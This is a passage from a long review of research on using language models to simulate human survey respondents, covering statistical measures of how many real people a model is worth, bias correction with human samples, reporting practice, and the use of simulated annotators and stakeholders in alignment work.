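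The exact training objective matters more than whether the data describe a distribution. Ziaei also trained Qwen3.5 9B with a reward equal to the share of people who had given the chosen answer. This sounds like a way to restore variety, but the standard deviation fell from 0.73 to 0.21 times the human one. With f for the human share of each answer and p for the model's probability, the average reward is

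Σ p(i) × f(i).

If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a model that copies these proportions receives an average reward of 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always says yes receives 0.60, so the reward favors always giving the majority answer. Cross-entropy against the human shares would instead be lowest when the model's probabilities match those shares.

This kind of training improves the second level for single questions, as stated distributions do. It doesn't need human answers to the new question, unlike calibration, which adjusts the answers afterwards. But it still doesn't teach a model which answers belong to the same person.

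### Choosing examples that cover a population

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, look for a small set of simulated respondents that covers as many kinds of people as possible. Each prompt contains a few real answers to earlier questions instead of a description. For a set L of simulated respondents and N people, they minimise

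g(L) = (1/N) × Σ min distance(h, l),

where the sum runs over the people h, and the minimum picks the respondent l in the set whose answers are closest to that person's.

The search is large because 50 students answering 20 questions give 1,000 real answers, and there are about 166 million ways to choose three of them for a single prompt. One of the team's shortcuts builds one candidate from each student's own answers, then adds candidates to a set one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the average distance most. Each candidate helps a larger set less than it would help a smaller one. For problems of this kind, the method achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement from the available candidates.

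Nguyen and colleagues tested sets of ten simulated students on 20 new maths questions, using six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured error as the share of questions on which either a student or the closest simulated student, but not both, was right. Running one randomly chosen prompt ten times gave an error of 0.35 to 0.46, depending on the model. The best of their methods reduced this to 0.30 to 0.35. Their methods also represented 500 participants in a Pew survey better than simpler alternatives did. In a third test, on descriptions of paintings, language models also stood in for the people being simulated.

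This method addresses the missing answer profiles that Kumagae and Kaneko found, so it goes further than matching the spread of answers to single questions. It only partly reaches the third level, because the measure uses each person's new answers to choose their closest counterpart. The method also needs real answers from the population, and a set chosen for coverage doesn't by itself give each kind of person the right weight.

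### Could many models serve as the population?

Models from different companies could, in principle, provide the individuality that one model lacks. Kriegmair and Wulff found that each of ten models had its own lasting way of rating words. But two models count as separate respondents only if they don't share most of their peculiarities.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

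| Data | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' choices had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

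These models predate the leading ones of 2026. Most of the questions had right answers, so the results may not carry over to opinions. People also share misconceptions, and the comparison with chance doesn't show whether people do so less than models.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, with no persona, to study how models differ on questions without right answers. One pattern accounted for 47.1% of the variance in their scores, and the next two for 12.0% and 6.8%. The 45 scores contain only about four independent patterns, as measured by the participation ratio.

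The main pattern reflects not a human personality trait but partly how readily a model claims feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it avoids socially undesirable answers. Models from one company could differ widely on it, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked for a typical human's answers, the models disagreed less on many items about inner experience. So the differences are real, but in a sample of 50 models they are largely differences in how assistants talk about themselves. The study had no human sample, so it doesn't show how many patterns people's scores would have contained.

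Mixing models can still widen the spread. Ziaei let a second, less accurate model answer for a random 5% of participants, which raised the standard deviation from 51% to 62% of the human value. But choosing the model at random adds no information about which participants hold unusual views.

### Have the obstacles proved tractable?

In 2025, Anthis and colleagues argued that simulation faced five tractable challenges: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, sycophancy (answers that please the user), "alienness" (human-like answers produced in non-human ways) and poor generalisation to new settings. They noted that most studies had tried only a few of the available methods. They also cited early successes, including a 2024 study of 70 US experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.91 with the real ones after adjustment for measurement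 error. That is a success at the first level, since it concerns differences between group averages.

Progress has been clearest on diversity, at least for single questions. Anthis and colleagues expected that asking a model to predict like an expert would increasingly work better than asking it to play a participant. At the time, they could cite only weak results from asking models to state the distribution of answers, one of which its own authors had called "wildly inaccurate". In Grief-Albert and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, had an error of 0.267, which was less than half the error from giving every answer an equal share and lower than that of any of the smaller models.

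Post-training can also make a model more human-like on experiments it has not seen, when that is the aim. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on psychology experiments, predicted people's responses in such experiments better than its base model, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in Binz and colleagues' data. But the skill is specialised. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur ranked second when it answered as individuals and last when it stated distributions. Better prediction of people in general also does not mean better prediction of a particular person. Adding participants' age, education and other details to the prompt changed the fit by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

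Bias has been harder to remove. Ziaei's base model had as much spread in the seven non-Western countries, taken together, as in the five Western ones, and the gap appeared only after post-training. Anthis and colleagues had suggested using base models to avoid some of these distortions, and base models have kept becoming more human-like with each generation. But the companies behind the most capable models don't release the base versions, so researchers can only use weaker base models.

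## How many human respondents is one model worth?

Running a model more times brings the simulated average closer to the model's own average but not to public opinion, so ten thousand runs can be worth fewer than 100 human respondents.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Suppose that a share μ of the public would say yes to a question, and that a model says yes with probability m. The model's bias is m − μ. The average of k independent runs has an expected squared error of

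(m − μ)² + m(1 − m)/k.

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first doesn't depend on k. A random sample of n people has no bias, so its expected squared error is only μ(1 − μ)/n. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of people whose average would be as accurate as the model's.

If 40% of a population would say yes to a question, an estimate of that share from a random sample of n people has an expected squared error of 0.24/n. A model that says yes 50% of the time has a squared bias of 0.01, which more runs don't reduce, so unlimited runs are only as accurate as a sample of 0.24/0.01 = 24 people. If the model says yes 45% of the time, they are as accurate as a sample of 0.24/0.0025 = 96.

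| Runs | Worth in people, model says yes 50% of the time | Worth in people, model says yes 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 19 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 87 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 95 |
| No limit | 24 | 96 |

The same formula applies when each run has its own randomly drawn persona, where m is the average probability over all the personas. Adding more personas of the same quality can't reduce the bias, though using better ones can.

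More training data doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proves that as a model of a given design trains on more data, its expected squared error in predicting an average approaches its squared bias. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training data represent the population. Yang concludes that a well-calibrated model can replace human samples in many studies where only averages matter. But this holds only if the bias is negligible, and researchers need human data to check that. Yang also excludes kinds of study with no parallel in the training data.

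### How ordinary statistics hide the bias

With 10,000 runs and a simulated rate of 50%, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 51%, far from the true 40%. A pollster with 24 respondents would get a result about as accurate, but would report a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Significance tests have the same problem, because with enough runs any difference in the model's probabilities becomes statistically significant. Suppose that 40% of both younger and older people support a policy, but the model answers yes 50% of the time for younger personas and 48% for older ones. If the simulated averages match the model's rates, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.78 with 100 runs per group and 0.005 with 10,000. The second result reflects a real difference in the model's rates, but it isn't evidence of any difference between people.

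Running each persona several times can add another kind of false precision. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns against pseudoreplication (analysing dependent observations as if they were independent). In the earlier three-persona example, the variance was 0.833 between personas and 0.667 between runs. With 100 such personas and ten runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is 0.095, but a formula that treats the 1,000 answers as independent gives 0.039.

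### Choosing the number of runs

With few runs, a confidence interval may be wide enough to include the human average despite the model's bias. Huang, Wu and Wang use this to choose the number of runs in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (revised June 2026). Their method needs calibration questions, similar questions that people have already answered.

For each calibration question, the researcher simulates many answers and calculates an interval from the first k of them:

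average ± 1.96 × s × √(C/k),

where s is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and C is a factor that widens the interval. The researcher then counts how often the human average falls outside the interval. The method selects the largest k for which this share is no more than 2.5%, provided that the share was also within the limit at every smaller k. The new question then gets k runs.

The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages come from samples. When an interval misses the true value, the sample average has about a 50% chance of falling beyond the true value, farther from the interval, where the miss is certain to be detected. The observed misses might therefore be only half of the real ones. The widening factor is necessary because a biased model's ordinary interval can't reach 95% coverage, no matter how many times the model is run.

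Dividing k by C gives what Huang, Wu and Wang call the hidden population size, which is the number of people in a pool that would produce errors as large as the model's. They compare the model to a call centre where more queries only reach the same pool of people again. The hidden population size expresses how large the errors are and isn't evidence that the model contains people. The method covers only one question at a time, so it can't show whether a respondent's answers to different questions fit together.

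The team tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. On 385 opinion questions from US surveys, GPT-4o had the largest hidden population, about 58, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 412 maths questions, which the models answered as school students, every model's figure was around 20 or lower. When the team applied the chosen number of runs to questions held back from calibration, the intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often.

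These figures are more useful for comparing models and subjects than as literal headcounts. The experiments used a more cautious interval formula than the one above, which gives an interval at least 1.5 times as wide for the same number of runs. The wider interval more than doubles the number of runs that pass.

The method also assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are random draws from the same question bank. A researcher who calibrates on health and politics has no guarantee for a question about an unfamiliar technology. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each one. It is also weaker when there are few calibration questions. With m calibration questions, the guaranteed coverage is about 95% minus √(2/m), or 85% for 200 questions. Coverage in the experiments was much closer to the target.

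### What the models of late 2026 are worth

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a simpler measure to newer models: the average variance of one person's answer divided by the model's average squared error. This extends the calculation behind the figure of 24 to many questions. Most of the models predicted the percentage of people who would choose each answer, so there was little noise between runs to average out. The table shows results for 961 questions from established surveys.

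| Source of the prediction | Worth in people |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 4 |
| Five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | 6–8 |
| Average human result for other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Human result for the same question in another population | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |
| All 16 models combined | 25 |

A model worth 23 people is typically off by about ten percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. These figures aren't directly comparable with Huang, Wu and Wang's, which depend on a model's largest errors rather than its average squared error.

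Some of the survey results may have been in the models' training data. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after the models were trained. The models were worth 7 to 49 people on these questions. They did better on them than on the older surveys because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model is more accurate. For surveys of Africa, Latin America and a wider range of countries, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people.

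An average worth can also hide serious errors on individual questions. The best model did better than its average worth on three-quarters of the questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error.

Combining models barely helped because they shared most of their errors, as models also do on multiple-choice tests. If their errors had been unrelated, the 16 models together would have been worth 207 people instead of 25. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

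### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

The simplest correction treats the model as r extra respondents. If n people give an average of x and the model predicts c, the combined estimate is

(n × x + r × c) / (n + r).

If 43% of 100 people say yes and a model worth 24 people predicts 50%, weighting the two figures by 100 and 24 gives a combined estimate of 44.4%. Bang and colleagues show that combining n people with a model worth r people is, on average, as accurate as surveying n + r people. Here, 100 people become 124, and the typical error falls by about 10%. With 1,000 people, the same model reduces it by only about 1%. The researcher needs earlier human data to estimate r, but a rough estimate is enough, because giving the model any weight between zero and twice the correct one is better, on average, than ignoring it.

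Pooling reduces the effect of the model's bias without removing it. Prediction-powered inference, which Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, review alongside related methods, aims for an unbiased estimate. In a simple version, the researcher interviews some people, simulates those same people and also simulates a much larger set of profiles from the same population. The estimate is

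human average + λ × (simulated average for all profiles − simulated average for the people interviewed),

where λ controls how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose that 41% of 200 people say yes, compared with 52% of their simulated counterparts and 50% of 10,000 simulated profiles. With λ = 1, the estimate is 39%. The model's bias appears in both simulated averages, so it cancels out.

The gain in precision depends on how well the simulation predicts differences between individuals. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human sample alone, where ρ is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. At a correlation of 0.2, about the average in the megastudy by Peng and colleagues, 200 people plus the simulation give the same precision as 208 people without it. At 0.6, they give the same precision as about 313. A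 poor choice of λ can increase the variance. With λ = 1, a correlation of 0.2 and simulated answers that vary as much as human ones, the variance is 1.6 times as large as without the simulation.

Jiang and Liu's own method learns the correction from examples. They trained a small network to predict human answers from the question and a set of simulated answers. To predict population averages, they gave it 50 answers from GPT-4o with different personas. To predict individuals, they gave it one answer from each of eight models, along with the person's demographics. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

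| | Uncorrected model | Network without simulated answers | Network with simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population averages, Twin-2K-500 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Population averages, US opinions | 15.5 | 11.7 | 7.6 |
| Population averages, school maths | 20.6 | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Individuals, Twin-2K-500 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Individuals, US opinions | 22.3 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Groups with the same profile, school maths | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

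The simulated answers clearly improved predictions of population averages. For individuals and small groups, a network trained without simulated answers already achieved at least two-thirds of the improvement, so most of it came from the human training data. That data included other people's answers to the same questions, so these results don't show that the method can predict individuals' answers to new questions.

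Human results can also go directly into the prompt. On 246 questions from weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people by itself and 33 when combined with 12 other models. Given real results from three other questions in the same survey, it was worth 39 people, and given results from half of the survey, it was worth 51. This works because a model that overestimates the answer to one question often overestimates the answers to related ones. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped.

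The largest gains were for subgroups, such as one party's voters. The best model was worth 27 group members by itself, but 163 when the prompt included the result for the whole population. But when a pollster had asked the same question within the previous five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 people, and pooling it with a model's prediction added at most 1%.

All these methods mainly improve estimates of population and group averages. They can't recover lasting differences between people that neither the prompt nor the human data contain.

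### The same 85 people, simulated 252 ways

How many respondents a model is worth also depends on how researchers use it, because their choices affect its accuracy. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) simulated the same 85 people with 252 configurations. The configurations differed in the model (nine, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini), the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model saw the items together or separately. Cummins considers most, if not all, of these choices defensible.

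The participants completed one questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve and another about their feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26. In the simulations, it ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so a researcher could have found a negative relationship, none at all or a strong positive one. A correlation based on 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1, so chance explains some of this variation but is unlikely to explain all of it.

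GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 reproduced the correlation most accurately, giving 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. No configuration was reliably good at everything, because success at reproducing this correlation was a poor predictor of success at ranking participants or matching the distribution of their answers. The correlation between participants' real and simulated scores never exceeded 0.36 on either questionnaire.

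### Checks that need little human data

Researchers can detect some failures before paying for a large human sample. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two quality checks and applies them to nine models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The models answered as a man, a woman or an average person, and rated on a 6-point scale how much various claims could harm particular groups.

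The first check is for logical consistency. If men give a claim an average rating of 2 and women give it 4, the average for both together can't be 5. Neumann and colleagues tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. It was plausible in only 12 that the average person's rating fell between the men's and women's ratings on at least 80% of claims. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average person's ratings across all claims on a topic, and 19 combinations passed it. The check may be harder to pass when a model's ratings for men and women are almost the same, because a small shift can then put the average person's rating outside the range.

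The second check tests whether differences between groups match what experts expect. Men and women should agree on obvious claims, such as "A circle is round", but differ on claims about abortion. Seven of the nine models produced a statistically significant gender gap on the obvious claims. The other two, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, showed no such gap on abortion. No model passed the full assessment.

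Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made the gender differences match expectations but made the model less logically consistent. Passing both checks wouldn't prove that simulated opinions are accurate, but the checks take little effort and failing them is a reason to stop.

### What a study should report

The evidence a study needs depends on how it will use the simulation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė accept language models for predicting the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not for replacing a human sample or calculating how many participants a study needs. That number is proportional to the variance of the answers. The median model in their audit produced 30% of the human variance on work performance, so a researcher who relied on it would recruit less than a third of the people needed to detect a difference of a given size.

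Existing studies often use weaker checks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers validate simulations, and some of the studies it covers rely on descriptive comparisons of answer patterns or on whether free-text explanations look plausible. The table combines Lin's reporting advice with what the results above imply.

| | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
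| Units | The number of personas, questions and total answers, and which of these the analysis treats as independent | Repeated runs are not additional people |
| Runs | The runs per persona and question, the temperature, which questions shared a conversation and the rule for stopping | More runs can make any bias statistically significant |
| Rewordings | Every wording and format tried, including rejected ones, with the results for each | A single wording can determine the result |
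| Models | The exact version, the date of use and separate results for each model | Companies can change a model without notice, and models share errors |
| Human benchmark | People's answers to the same questions, their consistency when asked again and the accuracy of a simple baseline | Only human data can reveal bias that all the runs share |

Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart that shows the result from every reasonable configuration. Researchers can also preregister, which means publicly recording the configuration they chose and the ones they rejected before they run the main simulation. This stops them from choosing a configuration because they like its result.

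If nobody has asked people the study's own questions, researchers can report the model's error on the most similar questions that people have answered. They should also explain why they expect the error on the new questions to be about the same.

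## Can simulated stakeholders be used in alignment work?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to what people intend and value. People want different things, so researchers often need many distinct respondents. They ask annotators which of two answers is better, survey the public or experts about values, collect principles for a model to follow, and bring groups together to discuss disputed questions. Simulated respondents could make this work much cheaper. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated preference labels for $6 per 1,000, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

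### Why a model needs to know who disagrees

Preference labels mostly feed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers from their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. A common scoring rule, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

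where r is an answer's score.

Suppose 60% of the labels favour answer A over answer B. The reward model fits these labels best when it scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The labels could come from 600 people who firmly prefer A and 400 who firmly prefer B, or from 1,000 people who all lean slightly towards A. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases, and training favours A. This suits the second population, but in the first it gives 400 people an answer they reject, even though a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would satisfy everyone.

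*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects that fitting the average preference treats human variation as noise. It defines three ways a model could reflect a population's range of views. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does.

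Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model meeting the last of these definitions would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It is also unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. But all three definitions require some knowledge of how people differ, and Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. If such a model then supplies the labels for training the next one, the next model has even less disagreement to learn from.

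*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) adds that a single moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. Averaging the views of two such clusters may produce a position that neither accepts.

### What real participants contributed

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,002 real US adults how a chatbot should behave. The project, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, built on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. The participants were chosen to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

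Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. To stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller, Huang and colleagues ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share who agree in each group:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

In the invented example below, group A contains 65% of the participants.

| | Agree, group A | Agree, group B | Agree, everyone | GAC |
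|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |
| Second statement | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0.58 |

Both statements have the same overall support, but the second scores higher on the measure. The study's cut-off was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both agree equally.

This calculation depends on how each person's votes are correlated. If a simulation reproduced the 76% but drew every vote independently, it would contain no real opinion groups, and the first statement would score about as well as the second. If the simulation exaggerated the differences between groups, principles that both sides could accept would be rejected.

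The public constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. It put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they measured and did equally well on tests of language and maths.

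But its answers to opinion surveys matched those of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take sides. People may want a chatbot to stay impartial on questions where they take sides themselves, so even a perfect simulation of their opinions on those questions wouldn't show which principles they would choose for it.

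The study has limits. Participants had to have heard of generative AI, the researchers chose the cut-off, and they had no direct measure of how closely the models followed their principles. Participants also agreed with each other more than one might expect. On the median statement, the shares voting for and against differed by 75 percentage points.

### Noise in place of annotators

AlpacaFarm is an early attempt to simulate disagreement between annotators, using models that are now outdated. Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap way to compare methods of training on preferences. They created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt format, the examples in the prompt and the number of comparisons per request. For the training labels, they also reversed 25% of the preferences at random to imitate the inconsistency of individual annotators.

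To measure variability, they calculated how often one label differed from the majority of three others.

| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.35 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated annotators | 0.26 |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels reversed | 0.43 |

The reversals bring the amount of disagreement to the human level and beyond, but they don't create individuals. If an annotator would prefer A with probability p, the probability after random reversals is

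0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

The noise reduces a 90% preference to 70% and a 60% preference to 55%, but it never reverses the majority preference. Dubois and colleagues likewise describe the noise as unbiased and the underlying preference function as unchanged.

Random reversals also increase total disagreement while reducing the part that comes from any lasting differences between the 13 annotators. Suppose one annotator has a lasting preference for short answers, so that labels from the same annotator correlate at 0.4 across pairs. If the labels are evenly split between the two options, independently reversing each with probability 0.25 multiplies the correlation by (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.25, which reduces it to 0.1.

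For AlpacaFarm's purpose, the simulation mainly needed noise. Its ranking of eleven systems correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. The noisy labels also reproduced over-optimisation, in which a chatbot trained too hard on a reward model gets worse in human evaluations while its reward score keeps rising. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce this decline, so a researcher using them would have wrongly concluded that more training always helps. Randomly reversing some labels seemed to produce the effect even without the pool of 13 simulated annotators.

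The noise was harmful when Dubois and colleagues trained a chatbot for direct use. Before this training, people preferred the chatbot's answers to those of a reference model 44% of the time. That figure was 43% after training on the noisy labels, 50% after training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% after training on human labels.

The human benchmark also left little room for minority tastes, because Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time.

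### Personas as annotators

Newer test sets use personas instead of random reversals. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) builds 1,586 synthetic people from US census records, then adds personality traits, values and habits by sampling from lists and using GPT-4. Each persona has 200 preference pairs, for a total of 317,200.

GPT-4 wrote both answers in every pair, first answering a question without seeing the persona and then rewriting that answer to suit the persona. The data set labels the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. This shows that GPT-4 can identify its own adaptations, but not that a person who fits the description would want them.

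Castricato and colleagues also compared GPT-4's answers with those of 80 human participants, several of whom chose the answers they thought each of 20 personas would prefer. Agreement between GPT-4 and the participants, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally popular options, a kappa of 0.7 means 85% agreement. GPT-4's answers therefore largely match people's ideas of what a given type of person wants, but both could reflect the same stereotype.

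Personas give each simulated annotator a lasting point of view, which random reversals can't do. But a chatbot that scores well on such a test set has learned to give answers that GPT-4 predicts 1,586 personas would prefer. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which studies whose preferences a developer should collect, still uses such data in one of its two benchmarks, *Roleplay*, a collection of personas with model-written preferences. The paper warns that similar descriptions have not been validated as a sign of similar preferences.

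Simulated preferences seem to be more useful for training when they are based on real people's answers. *PLURAL* (2026) generates preference data from people's responses to a values survey. In a test limited to India, this data was more effective for training than data from synthetic personas that weren't based on survey responses. A model still wrote the preferences in both cases.

The PRISM data set, which *PRISM-X* (2026) uses to test personalised training, contains the preferences of 1,500 real participants in 75 countries. They described their values, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, talked with several models and rated the replies. PERSONA took its questions from PRISM but replaced the participants who had asked them with simulated people.

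### When models replace annotators without personas

Developers also have models label data directly, with no persona. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples. It cites earlier work in which models disagreed less than human annotators did. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also concludes that models' judgments understate human disagreement.

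According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), different models disagree much more on texts that divide human coders. A team could use disagreement between models to decide which texts to send to more people, but they still wouldn't know which people hold which view.

Before replacing annotators with a model, teams usually check whether it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a check of this kind. In its simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups of annotators passed at high rates, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated the pool. The paper recommends a variant of the test for teams that want to represent each perspective. The standard check is least informative on the most contested questions, where annotators agree least. The paper advises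 against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because at very low levels even a model that answers at random can pass.

### Experts who agree too much

A developer who distrusts majority opinion might ask experts instead. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether models can simulate professional philosophers, who study many of the questions about values that alignment raises. They took the profiles of 277 philosophers from an academic website and compared the philosophers' published views on 100 questions with simulated answers. Each persona prompt gave a philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. Answers ranged from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept".

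| | Average variance per question | Answers available |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 0.062 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 49% |

The models ran at a temperature of zero, which hides any variation within a persona.

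The models also relied heavily on philosophers' specialisms when simulating their views. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the simulations, the average gap was 69 points. Four models also made specialists in the philosophy of biology more likely to hold a "biological" view of personal identity, by about 43 points on average, although the survey reported no significant difference. The shared word is probably the reason, as the view concerns whether a person is essentially a living organism, which is not a question that biologists settle. However, GPT-5.1 was right to associate the philosophy of religion strongly with belief in God, since 78% of real specialists do believe.

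An alignment team that consulted these simulated experts would find more agreement than exists, and a person's field would appear to nearly determine their view. The prompts did not describe philosophers' religious convictions, and the models did worst on religion, where the error was almost twice that on the philosophy of science.

The main weakness of the study is its missing data. The philosophers had answered only 19.1% of the questions, presumably those that interested them. If people skip questions on which they have no firm view, the recorded answers vary more than a complete set would. Suppose the missing answers had a variance of 0.030 around the same average. The variance of all the answers would then be

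0.191 × 0.062 + 0.809 × 0.030 = 0.036,

which is below the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the original Llama. Nobody knows the true variance of the missing answers, and it could also be higher than 0.062. A fairer comparison would include only those simulated answers for which the real philosopher had given one.

Missing data makes the results on connections between questions even less certain. Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation between each pair of questions among philosophers and in each simulation. The two sets of correlations had a match of only 0.04 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. But if philosophers had skipped questions at random, only about ten of the 277 would have answered both questions in a typical pair (277 × 0.191²). The real overlap is probably larger, since some people answer many questions, but correlations from so few people are very noisy, and even a second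 sample of philosophers might match the first poorly. The specialist effects are more convincing. Some of these comparisons involved fewer than five specialists in Shi and Haupt's own sample, but they could check the effects against the larger survey.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers, using pairs of right and wrong answers. The correlations between questions became more realistic in overall strength, but the variance fell by a third, and on 15 questions the model gave the same answer for every philosopher.

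### Deliberation without listeners

Participants in a deliberation need to start from realistic positions and respond to one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both in September 2026 with six models, including GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

GPT-6 Sol answered eight policy questions from two national surveys as 640 Korean personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. With no persona, its answers were 41 percentage points from the survey results on average. Calling the respondent a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding four demographic facts reduced it to 30. Adding a full life story to these facts raised it to 31. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group in the survey favoured a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 and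 wrong in 51, with ten ties.

The personas' answers also varied much less than real people's. In the original questionnaires, people chose their first and second priorities from a list. Two real people from the same demographic cell chose the same pair 4–8% of the time, compared with 46–47% for two GPT-6 Sol personas. For two draws from one distribution, the chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities, so a 46% match rate corresponds to about two equally popular pairs of options (1 / 0.46), and the human rates correspond to between 13 and 27. The prompts gave these personas different life stories, but the differences had little effect on the models' answers.

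Jang and colleagues then put simulated respondents into groups of six, with three on each side of a question, and had them discuss it for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% changed sides. The transcripts looked like good deliberation, with respectful arguments that increasingly responded to earlier speakers.

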